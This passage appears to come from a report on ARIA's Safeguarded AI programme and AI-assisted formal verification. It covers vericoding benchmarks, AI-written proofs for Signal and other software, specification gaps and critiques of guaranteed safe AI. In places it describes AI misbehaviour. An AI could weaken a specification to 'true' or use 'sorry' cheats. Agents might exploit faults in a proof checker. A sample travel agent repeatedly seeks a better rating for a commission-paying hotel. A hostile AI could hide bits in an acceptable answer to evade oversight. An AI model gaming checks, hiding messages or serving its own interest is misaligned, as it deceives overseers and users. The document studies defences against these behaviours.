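ARIA received enough good proposals to fund more than it had planned. It had called for three to six building teams and one red team, and by mid-October it had announced eight projects worth £22 million in total. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. ARIA is still accepting proposals, and Innovate UK Business Connect lists the usual award as £2.5–3.5 million.

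These projects have had little time to produce anything. A team that started on the planned date of 1 September would have finished its first sprint in late October and would now be near the end of its second six-week building period. If it continues until November 2027, it will have time for about eight sprints.

The theory work, which began earlier, is meant to produce a single dissertation-length document defining the languages in which people and AI systems will write models, specifications and proof certificates. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described that document as forthcoming, although several of the theory projects had closed and others were continuing.

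One of the original physical applications has also made some progress. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified promising uses for AI. It is now working with industrial partners. The first phase was meant to produce this groundwork, but it is some distance from an AI that manages a supply chain with a proven limit on the risk of harm. In late November ARIA still wrote about the programme's demonstrations in the future tense.

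### A shorter path, or a nearer goal?

A supporter can argue that faster AI progress let the programme skip a stage. ARIA had planned to pay for abilities that the big AI companies then developed at their own expense, and a specialised model built with the £18 million award might have been out of date before anyone used it. Cancelling the award freed the money for tools that any future model can use. ARIA will release these tools openly, so AI companies can train their models on them. On this view, keeping to the 2024 plan would have wasted public money.

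This is convincing for the production of proofs, but it does not explain the change in applications. If AI had sped up every stage of the work, a verified grid controller should also have become achievable sooner, and ARIA would have had a reason to bring the demonstration forward. Instead, it dropped the funding round meant to lead to it. Dalrymple's explanation suggests that faster AI progress had reduced the time available by more than it had reduced the work required.

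The new goal is also easier, because verifying a firewall requires no model of weather, machinery or people. Earlier projects had already shown that similar software could be verified, so the new question is whether AI can make this cheap enough to use widely. Success could protect many people, but it would not answer the second and third objections in Dalrymple's table, which concerned learned controllers and their use in the physical world. Even for software, Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) says that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

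The programme is poor evidence about how long verified control of physical systems will take, because ARIA changed course before any team had attempted the full demonstration. Nobody learned whether 2028 was realistic. ARIA has kept the goal and still names grid balancing and clinical trials among the fields where it might show results. Ammann expected to return to physical systems as the tools matured, but left open whether there would be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year. Without another call, a demonstration on the original terms would have to come from a surviving first-phase project such as HASH's, or from someone outside the programme.

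## How much of the proving can AI now do?

AI can now write nearly all of the proof for some widely used software, but people still have to decide what to prove.

### The cost of proof by hand

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the usual measure of how much work proof took before AI. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The group proved 7,500 of the lines of C correct, using a proof of 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line verified. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new research. Roughly 12 of those went into verifying the kernel itself, a rate of about 600 lines per person per year.

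The results have held up. seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports no violation of a verified property since the team finished the proof in 2009. The seL4 website also cites a study that used a tool called Csmith to look for cases where C compilers produced wrong code. The researchers found such errors in every compiler they tested except the verified one, CompCert, on which they spent about six years of processor time.

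DARPA's HACMS programme, which tested verified software against expert attackers, used two aircraft. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers first developed their tools on a hobby quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The unmodified quadcopter was easy to hijack. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a demonstration in which hackers got in through an unpatched flaw in the video camera, overwrote the keys that protected the radio link, and flew the aircraft back to their base.

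Researchers in DARPA's HACMS programme used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA (2025). At the end of the programme, a red team with access to the design documents and source code attacked the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board, and failed to take control. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attackers used rogue camera software and an infected USB stick to compromise some subsystems mid-flight, but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation. One HACMS project used seL4, whose proofs cover the kind of separation between programs that can contain such an attack.

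### Vericoding

Vericoding means having AI generate a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer supplies hints such as invariants, and an automatic solver fills in most of the logical steps. Lean usually needs a more explicit proof.

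Bursuc and colleagues gave nine AI models the tasks that passed their quality checks. Most tasks asked for a single function, and typical solutions were under 100 lines. If the proof checker rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and tried again. Models had five attempts per task, or ten for a difficult set about arithmetic on very large numbers. A script threw out answers that used cheats such as Lean's "sorry" command, which marks a step as unproved but lets the file compile.

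| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The models wrote the code easily but struggled with the proofs. Verus was harder than Dafny partly because its programs use a computer's fixed-size number types, so a proof must rule out overflow, where a result is too large to store. Bursuc and colleagues attributed the low Lean score mainly to training, since the models had mostly seen Lean used for mathematics.

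*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT thesis supervised by Tegmark, retested AI on 423 of the better Lean tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of them in 2025, and GPT-5.4, used in almost the same way, solved 24.6%. Yao then allowed GPT-5.4 to reason before answering, keep its earlier attempts in view and search Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib. With up to 10 calls to the model per task, it solved 60.3%, for about 15 cents a task. With up to 50 calls, it solved 95.0%. The 2025 figures therefore understated what AI could do, because the test greatly restricted how the models could work.

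Costs also fell. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that its agent solved 100 software tasks using the model Claude Fable 5 for $350. An earlier agent using the same model solved 86 for $2,011.

Performance on short tasks is a limited guide to performance on large systems, where a proof must fit into thousands of existing definitions. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* gave an example of a theorem from seL4 that two language models failed to prove. The models chose some sensible proof steps but also cited lemmas that did not exist. However, they reasoned for only about a minute, which is a weak test given how much Yao's results improved with more attempts.

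### AI proofs about real software

Better evidence comes from software that people already use. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages. An agent guided by people first wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed that it established the approved specification.

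One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after such a theft. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code. They total about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor's instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the same day, gives the figure as "over three million lines".

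AI also wrote the code and the proofs for Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library. The library covers every algorithm used by pyca/cryptography, an established Python package, with separate assembly code for six kinds of processor. For each version, a Lean proof shows that the code computes the specified algorithm and that its running time does not reveal secret data. The developers can let AI try elaborate optimizations for speed, because the proof will fail if the code computes the wrong result.

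Security companies are extending such proofs to whole programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a Linux process from start to finish, including the standard C library built into the program. Zellic and V12 used AI models guided by human experts, and believe the proof is the first of its kind published for 64-bit x86, the instruction set of most PCs.

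These projects and Claude's proofs about 123 libraries show that AI can handle proof search for serious software. But cryptography is a favourable case, because its algorithms have precise mathematical definitions and experts have spent decades working out what security should mean.

### From mathematics to software

AI-written proofs in mathematics can run to millions of lines. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent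 checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version rewritten with Claude. At about 76,000 lines, it was more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proved the same theorems, so the number of lines is a poor measure of how hard a proof is.

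| Work | Approximate number of lines |
|---|---|
| seL4, proved by hand | 200,000 |
| Signal's code | 6.5 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | 17 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | 76,000 |
| Security properties of 123 libraries | 180 million |

The abilities that carry over to software are searching for a proof, dividing it into parts and using the errors a checker reports to correct it. Software is easier in one respect, because a Signal user needs to know only that the proof is valid, whereas mathematicians also want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true. They can't yet learn that from the machine-checked proof. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of AI still leaves the central argument resting on 13 unproved statements, although the Lean version proves everything.

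Experts had already checked Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. A new program usually has no checked statement of what must be proved, so someone must write one and others must review it.

Even mathematicians can get a statement wrong. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it, and someone who tried would discover the mistake.

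Long definitions make such errors harder to see. The AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. No human had carefully checked those definitions, so Xena Project considers the existence of the proof to be the best evidence that the statement is right. That reasoning does not work for software, because a specification that leaves out a requirement is easier to prove.

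### Choosing the specification

One of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks, slightly simplified here, shows how a correct proof can accompany a useless program. The AI must write a heap, a data structure that returns stored items smallest first, with one operation to insert an item and another to remove one. It must also prove that emptying the heap produces a sorted list.

Suppose a hospital uses the heap for its emergency waiting list, where 1 marks the most urgent patients. Suppose also that the whole specification is that emptying the heap after any series of insertions gives a list y₁, …, yₘ with y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₘ.

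If a program's insert operation does nothing, its heap starts empty and each insertion leaves it unchanged, so by induction it is always empty. Emptying it gives a list with no items, so none are in the wrong order. The program therefore meets the specification for every possible input, and a proof checker will accept the proof, even though a hospital using the program would lose every patient entered into it.

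The specification must require each value to come out exactly as often as it went in. For patients with urgencies 3, 1 and 2, this and the rule about order allow only one answer, 1, 2 and 3. If the specification checked the number of items rather than how often each value appears, a program that stored a 1 in place of every item would also pass, returning 1, 1 and 1.

The new version still sets no time limit, so a program could try one order after another until it reached a sorted one. With 20 different items there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. The specification also covers only urgency, so when two patients are equally urgent, it doesn't require the one who arrived first to be seen first.

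Each omission is easy to fix once someone notices it, but a proof checker cannot find it, because the proof is valid. A simple test that inserts 3, 1 and 2 would expose the first two faulty programs, which is a good reason to keep testing software that has a proof.

The heap task comes from a group that Bursuc and colleagues reported separately because its weaker specifications allowed more trivial solutions. In that group, 41.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 26.8% of the other Lean tasks. They also inspected a sample of successful answers in all three languages. About 9% of the specifications in the sample were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. A high vericoding score therefore includes some programs that do not do what their users wanted.

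In real software the gaps can be harder to spot. The 123 libraries in Anthropic's project came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme for testing open-source software, and Claude's work involved turning tests into proofs. Starting from tests saves people from writing a specification for every library, but it can limit what the proof covers. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes this limit in OSS-Verify, which derives specifications mechanically from existing tests. Each proof covers only the sequence of calls in its test. If a test opens a file, reads it once and closes it, the proof doesn't cover a program that reads the file twice. The proposed remedy is to specify every permitted order of calls, so that the guarantee applies to any program that follows the rules.

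Developers also have to stop the AI from weakening the specification. An AI that can edit it could replace it with "true", which any program satisfies. *LARK* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI-written GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The task sets the theorem to be proved before the AI writes any code, so a mistake by the AI can make the proof fail but cannot produce a certificate for the wrong theorem.

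### Modelling the language and the hardware

A proof about a program also needs an exact account of what each instruction does. *seL4*, the first paper on the seL4 kernel, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the kernel's binary matched the meaning of its C code.

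The AI proofs about Signal and x86, like Claude's about the 123 libraries, cover machine code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. They rely instead on a mathematical description of the processor. When told to shift a 32-bit number left by 32 places, for example, an x86 processor leaves the number unchanged, because it uses only the last five bits of the shift count. Someone writing the description might reasonably expect the result to be zero. If the description contained that mistake, AI could produce a valid proof about a program that gives wrong answers on a real chip.

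AI can also draft these descriptions, as it did for Verified Garbage. The developers still reviewed them by hand, because every proof for a given processor depends on them. Leip calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V, a newer and simpler instruction set.

This work should still get easier over time. One good description can serve every program that runs on the same kind of processor, and engineers can test it by running instructions on a real chip and comparing the results. They have no such reference for checking a specification of what users want. But the descriptions cover only the chip's intended logic, not physical faults such as Rowhammer.

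### Trusting the proof checker

For years, Lean's developers found very few serious faults in its kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might secretly exploit a fault instead of writing a real proof. By December, Breitner had seen no agent try this unless told to.

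He responded by building con-leche, a checker with its own proof. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker that would let it accept a false theorem. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

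The guarantee still assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains no contradiction and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof correctly. A fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also undo the guarantee. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A false theorem would have to get past both versions, and the same compiler fault is very unlikely to affect both.

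The Riemann proof passed Lean's official kernel and several other checkers from independent developers. The communities ran these checks on a plain export of the proof so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

AI has helped more with proof checkers than with any other part of the work left to people, because a proof checker is small and has an exact specification. The next difficulty is the size of the libraries to be checked. De Moura reports proposals for mathematical libraries of more than a billion lines, which are too large for the current method of using outside checkers.

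### Maintaining the proofs

A proof applies only to the version of the software it was written for, so the seL4 developers recheck their proofs before accepting any change to the code. Those proofs have grown from 200,000 lines to 1.3 million, partly because they now cover more properties. At 2009 rates, the work of keeping that much proof up to date was a strong reason not to start verifying software.

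Proofs can also stop working even when nobody has changed them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the owners of a small website rechecked its 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The owners also found 13 statements on their web pages that went beyond what the files proved.

AI should make much of this maintenance easy. The rewriting of the Riemann proof showed that AI can replace almost an entire proof without changing the theorems. When programmers make code faster without changing what it does, the old specification still applies, and AI can search for a new proof, overnight if necessary.

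When a program's behaviour is meant to change, people have to decide what the new behaviour should be before AI can prove that the program is correct. Suppose the hospital decides that children should be seen before adults with the same urgency, and that anyone who has waited four hours should move up one level of urgency. A correct new program would break the old rule about order, so AI could not prove that it met the old specification. Before anyone could write the new theorem, the hospital would have to decide how the two new rules interact, for example whether an adult who has just moved up goes ahead of a child already at that level.

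## What still resists proof?

Most of AI's successes in verification have been with ordinary code, which programmers divide into parts with known purposes. A neural network has no such parts. Training sets its parameters, often billions of numbers, and researchers can explain the role of only a few of them. Even a program that people understand completely acts on a physical and social world that nobody can fully describe in mathematics.

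### The neural network itself

The interval bound is a basic tool for proving something about a network. The verifier starts with a range of inputs and computes, at each step, a range that is certain to contain the result. If the final range lies within the permitted outputs, no input in the starting range can cause a violation.

Omohundro's example of x − x, mentioned earlier, shows how such bounds can be correct but loose. With x between 0 and 1, the simple rule for subtraction gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0.

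In a network, each layer works on the previous layer's results, so the looseness builds up. For example, suppose the first layer of a toy network turns x and y into u = x + y and v = x − y, and the second computes (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2, which are just x and y again. If x and y lie in [−1, 1], the interval bounds for u and v are [−2, 2], and so are the bounds for the second layer's outputs, which is twice their true range. A network made of 50 copies of this pair has 100 layers. If its inputs are known to within 0.001, its true outputs are too, but the interval bounds allow an error of about 1.1 trillion, which is too loose for a verifier to rule anything out.

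In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro pointed out that a verifier can shrink the error by splitting the input range. Cutting [0, 1] into 1,000 pieces narrows the bounds on x − x to −0.001 and 0.001. But the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and cutting the range of each into only ten pieces gives 10⁷⁸⁴ combinations.

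Rounding also makes proof harder, because a GPU rounds its results as it adds numbers, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. If 10,000 rounding errors all point the same way, the total error is 10,000 times the size of one, but if they are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 100 times the size of one. A participant in the same discussion argued that any useful bound for Llama 3.1 405B would have to assume random errors. An adversary who controlled the order of addition could break that assumption and, the participant thought, might steer the model into dangerous behaviour.

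Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, an automated software-testing tool that about a million developers use. In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he nevertheless described even a small model with a few billion parameters as "wildly larger" than verification tools could usefully handle. Llama 3.1 405B is about a hundred times that size. Proofs can succeed when the task is narrow and the physics is simple, as with the neural car controller mentioned earlier. Newer methods build verification into training, but Delgrange (2026) finds in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that they either need an accurate model of the surroundings in advance or do not scale to large domains.

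Even a tight bound might have little to do with safety. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proof that a language model's probabilities for the next word all lie between 0 and 1, which is no evidence about whether the model's advice is harmful.

Tegmark would avoid the problem by using networks to write verified code and then deploying only the code. In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he conjectured that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of the networks' knowledge as verified code. If he is right, more powerful AI could be easier to control. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He would welcome such software wherever it did, but expects people to keep using networks for some tasks. Verified programs for single tasks can't settle this disagreement,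 which is about tasks that nobody knows how to write a program for.

### Checking each action instead

Proof-carrying contracts, proposed by Ciliberto and colleagues in October 2026, require an AI agent to attach a proof to every action but leave its neural network unverified. The agent works inside an "Airlock", a sealed computing environment that checks the proofs. It can reach the outside only through the tools that the contract lists, such as one for booking hotels.

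The Airlock itself formulates the statement that the agent has to prove. Each tool comes with a small world model of what might happen when the agent uses it, including price changes and replies from outside services. The agent must prove two things:

- Every situation the model allows, both during the action and at its end, satisfies the contract.
- The model allows at least one situation.

The second requirement prevents the agent from getting permission for actions that nobody has modelled. If a request falls outside what the model covers, the model allows no situations, so any claim about "every" situation it allows is automatically true. The contract may also hide facts from the agent, so the proof has to work for every starting situation that fits what the agent can see.

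Suppose the family in the travel example has already committed 900 of its 2,000 euros, and the booking tool's model allows for fees of up to 5%. The agent can prove that a room priced at 1,040 euros fits the budget, because the worst case is 900 + 1,092 = 1,992 euros. It can't prove this for a room at 1,050 euros, which could bring the total to 2,002.50 euros. The contract doesn't need a separate limit for each booking, so the agent can divide the money as it likes.

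In the sample session that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the travel agency's AI first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the request fails because the hotel has no rating. The AI then asks for a rating, gets 5 out of 10, and asks again for a better one. It gets the same answer because the Airlock has recorded the first rating. The AI gives up and books a hotel rated 8. The Airlock enforces the contract without detecting the conflict of interest. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract holds at every moment whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious, as long as their assumptions about the rest of the system are true.

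Those assumptions contain much of the original difficulty. The ratings come from an "expert", which can be an AI model with a fixed prompt, and the parties agree to treat its verdict as the truth. A hotel that got an undeserved rating by submitting flattering photographs would still qualify. The world models can also be mistaken, and Ciliberto and colleagues write, "A wrong model could invalidate safety in practice." If the hotel in the budget example really charges a 10% fee, the approved room costs 1,144 euros and the family goes 44 euros over its limit despite a valid proof.

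The method works best for payments, bookings and access to documents, because the companies that run those services can describe precisely what the services do. Such a description is much harder to write for actions that affect machinery, human bodies or public opinion.

### When the world model is wrong

In the guaranteed safe AI framework, Dalrymple and colleagues likewise require a proof only "relative to the world model". Suppose a verifier proves that the risk of a disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the proof sets no limit on the risk. The bound on the total risk is then

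0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099,

or about 1%. Almost all of this comes from doubt about the model. If the verifier improved its part to one in a billion, the total would still be about 1%.

The true risk may be much lower, since a wrong model does not always lead to disaster. If it does so one time in a hundred, a 1% chance of a wrong model means a one in 10,000 risk of disaster from this source. But these figures need evidence that a proof cannot provide. If 300 independent models built by the same method were all right, we could be 95% confident that the method's error rate was below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it was below one in a million would take about three million successes.

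Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the two critiques she considered most substantive, by Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson. Dickson had argued that a proof can only cover a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. His example was NASA's Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers could guarantee that bugs would not make its software fail, but not that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

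Ammann agreed that no model is perfect but replied that models don't have to be exact. A model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting its value. If the real temperature stays below 50, any proof that relies on this limit holds. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. Ammann used the same idea to answer Dickson's objection that a model would need complete data about the starting conditions. A range of possible conditions is enough if the proof covers all of it.

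This answers the objection that inexact models are useless, but cautious models can make a system much less useful. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If its world model also has to cover ice, where the car might brake at only 1 m/s², the safety controller must keep 112.5 metres clear. The guarantee is sounder, but the car is hardly usable in a city. Loose interval bounds cause the same problem, because a range wide enough to be certainly correct may be too wide to allow any useful action.

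Ammann also relies on monitoring to catch a model's mistakes. She cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation where engineers represented the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three imaginary springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody has proved how large the error can be, but a monitor could detect when the ball departs from the prediction and hand over to a backup controller. If a monitor caught 99% of serious errors while the backup could still recover, the 1% in the calculation above would fall to one in 10,000. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot that learned in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because it has no data on the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark the route as uncertified before the robot enters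 it.

Dickson expected guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann considers this less of a handicap than it seems. As with the braking controller in the first section, the verifier only has to check, about two steps ahead, that the backup can still take over safely. The method suits systems with a safe fallback, such as stopping a car, but an AI advising a government has no such fallback.

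A hostile AI could also hide a message in an answer that passes every check. If a million schedules for a power grid are equally acceptable, the choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Where requiring a unique answer is impractical, the verifier could limit the AI's freedom to choose among acceptable answers.

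### DNA machines and chatbots

The sharpest dispute about modelling is over machines that make DNA to order. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and that any biochemical design an AI produces should be provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compared this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that the calculations would require quantum chemistry.

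Ammann and Omohundro both answered by narrowing the claim. Ammann suggested checking whether any protein in a proposed virus could help it enter a human cell. Comparing the virus's proteins with those on the surface of human cells would take far less work than simulating a whole body. The test would be deliberately overcautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. She presented it as a thought-provoking possibility and admitted that it was too hard for the technology of the time. The test would also miss dangers that do not depend on infecting people, such as a crop disease.

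Omohundro, responding online to Hatfield-Dodds's talk, said the machine need not work out what is safe. A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that nobody can make the machine produce anything else. This specification is much more achievable, and it would be valuable against an AI trying to misuse the machine. But the proof would show only that the machine obeys the list. The board would have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers who want a new one would have to wait for its approval.

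Dickson also thought nobody should expect a chatbot proven never to misinform. Ammann agrees that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also excludes chaotic systems and those that depend on what particular individuals do. She considers power grids, supply chains and some research processes better candidates. She hopes a common workflow could produce many narrow AI systems for domains like these, which together would cover a wide range of work.

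Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because developers still have to persuade others that their world model is accurate. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets outsiders examine them. The two positions are compatible, since the world model could record the analysis that Hatfield-Dodds wants. The important question is how much of the danger the model leaves out, which people can only judge case by case.

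### Specifying safety for a society

In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Wei Dai, a commenter with experience in cryptography, raised a problem that better physics would not solve. Suppose a man lives in an impregnable fortress, and an AI persuades him to give up his goals with a philosophical argument that is convincing but wrong. Has he kept his property? A specification would have to distinguish persuasion from subversion, which requires an account of what people's goals really are. Dai saw no such account and doubted that philosophers would produce one in time.

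Dai's second worry came from experience with cryptography, where researchers often prove a design secure and later find that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong. It can also be hard to tell which code a guarantee covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from a company that promotes formal verification. The company answered that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. Users were at risk either way, because they run the whole library.

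Omohundro replied that AI-driven attacks on banks, elections and communications will force society to write defensive rules whether or not philosophers are ready. He described his narrower proposals, such as proofs about voting systems, as only a first stage. He thought provable infrastructure could later put absolute limits on the world's total computing power and on how far AI systems can improve themselves.

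Dai asked how such a modest first stage could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro said he would welcome a pause and had signed a letter calling for one, but he expected it to bring only a short delay, which people should use to build the components of provable safety. His answer deals with measurable threats. Engineers can at least try to enforce a numerical limit on computing power, for example. But Omohundro did not define subversion, so Dai's fortress remains an open problem for any specification meant to protect people from manipulation.

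### Is proof the only safe path?

The 2023 paper's subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general human-level abilities. Tegmark and Omohundro argue for this in four steps:

1. Gödel's completeness theorem states that if a statement is true in every model of a set of axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. ("Model" here is a logician's term for any structure in which the axioms are true.)
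2. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. People therefore need systems with safety proofs. They also need to see the proofs, because an adversary could fake any other kind of evidence.

For a computer in isolation, the second step is right and doesn't need Gödel, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But real machines have far too many states to check, so a safe system can have a proof in principle that no human or AI is able to find.

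The step fails for physical systems. Suppose engineers know only that a car's brakes achieve at least 4 m/s², although they always achieve 5. They can't prove from this that the car will stop within 25 metres from 15 m/s, because at 4 m/s² it would need about 28. The completeness theorem then implies that some world consistent with the engineers' axioms contains a crash. But the real car always stops in 22.5 metres, so that crash can't happen. The proof is missing because the engineers know too little about the brakes, not because the car has a flaw that an AI could exploit.

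The third step assumes that a powerful AI will probably find a weakness if one exists, but the existence of a weakness does not show that anyone can exploit it. For example, anyone can in principle open an encrypted file by guessing its key, so the claim that nobody without the key can read it is strictly false. But a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and an attacker making a billion billion guesses a second for ten billion years would have less than one chance in 10⁴¹ of success. An AI might discover a cleverer attack, so a proof that none exists would be worth having.

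The strongest point, in the fourth step, is that a hostile AI can forge test results or persuade inspectors but cannot make a sound checker accept a false theorem. In a December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, however intelligent the adversary. But someone still has to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, and that evidence comes from measurements an adversary might tamper with. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this problem. They list provably valid sensors among their research challenges because an attacker could alter the output of a single camera, and they suggest comparing several sensors. If ordinary evidence is worthless against a superhuman adversary, so is the evidence for the world model, and a proof based on that model does not solve the problem.

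Even if these objections hold, proof is still very valuable against a capable attacker, though it isn't the only defence. Complex systems that nobody has verified usually contain flaws, and AI is now good at finding them, as the long-hidden bugs in open-source libraries showed. Proof removes whole classes of such flaws. Ammann similarly argues that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment as part of a wider portfolio. Hatfield-Dodds also wants verification in the portfolio, so the two disagree mainly about how much it can contribute.

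### Does incompleteness rule out safety proofs?

Some critics have looked for a mathematical reason why safety proofs must fail. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that no fixed verifier can certify every case in which an AI has followed its rules. Each case is a string of bits that encodes an input, the AI's output and the policy it should follow. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a patterned string has lower complexity than a random one of the same length.

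Hasan's theorem states that, once n is large enough, a sound formal theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n". The complexity of x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose the theory could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print x. The program would need only a description of the theory, say 10,000 bits, and the number n, which takes about 20 more. A program of roughly 10,020 bits would therefore print x, which contradicts the proven claim that the shortest such program has more than a million.

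The theorem is correct, but Hasan wrongly infers from it that the verifier cannot certify compliance for all highly complex cases. The contradiction comes entirely from the second half of the statement, which is about complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that complexity cannot be proved beyond a certain point. Compliance alone can be easy to prove. For example, a list of a million random speeds between 0 and 50 km/h will almost certainly have a complexity of more than five million bits. If the policy is that no speed may exceed 50, a simple program can still go through the list and prove that every entry complies, though it can't prove that the list is complex.

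Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each of the AI's outputs, much as in proof-carrying contracts. If his conclusion were right, this remedy would fail too, because there would be no proof to attach in the cases the theory could not certify.

An earlier paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used computability theory to argue that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will avoid unsafe actions. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, noted that many popular summaries similarly took this to mean that complex AI must have unintended consequences. If that were true, it would undermine the established field of formal verification. Such limits, like Turing's 1936 result, do not prevent engineers from proving a particular design safe, so the practical obstacles are the size of networks and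 the quality of models and specifications.

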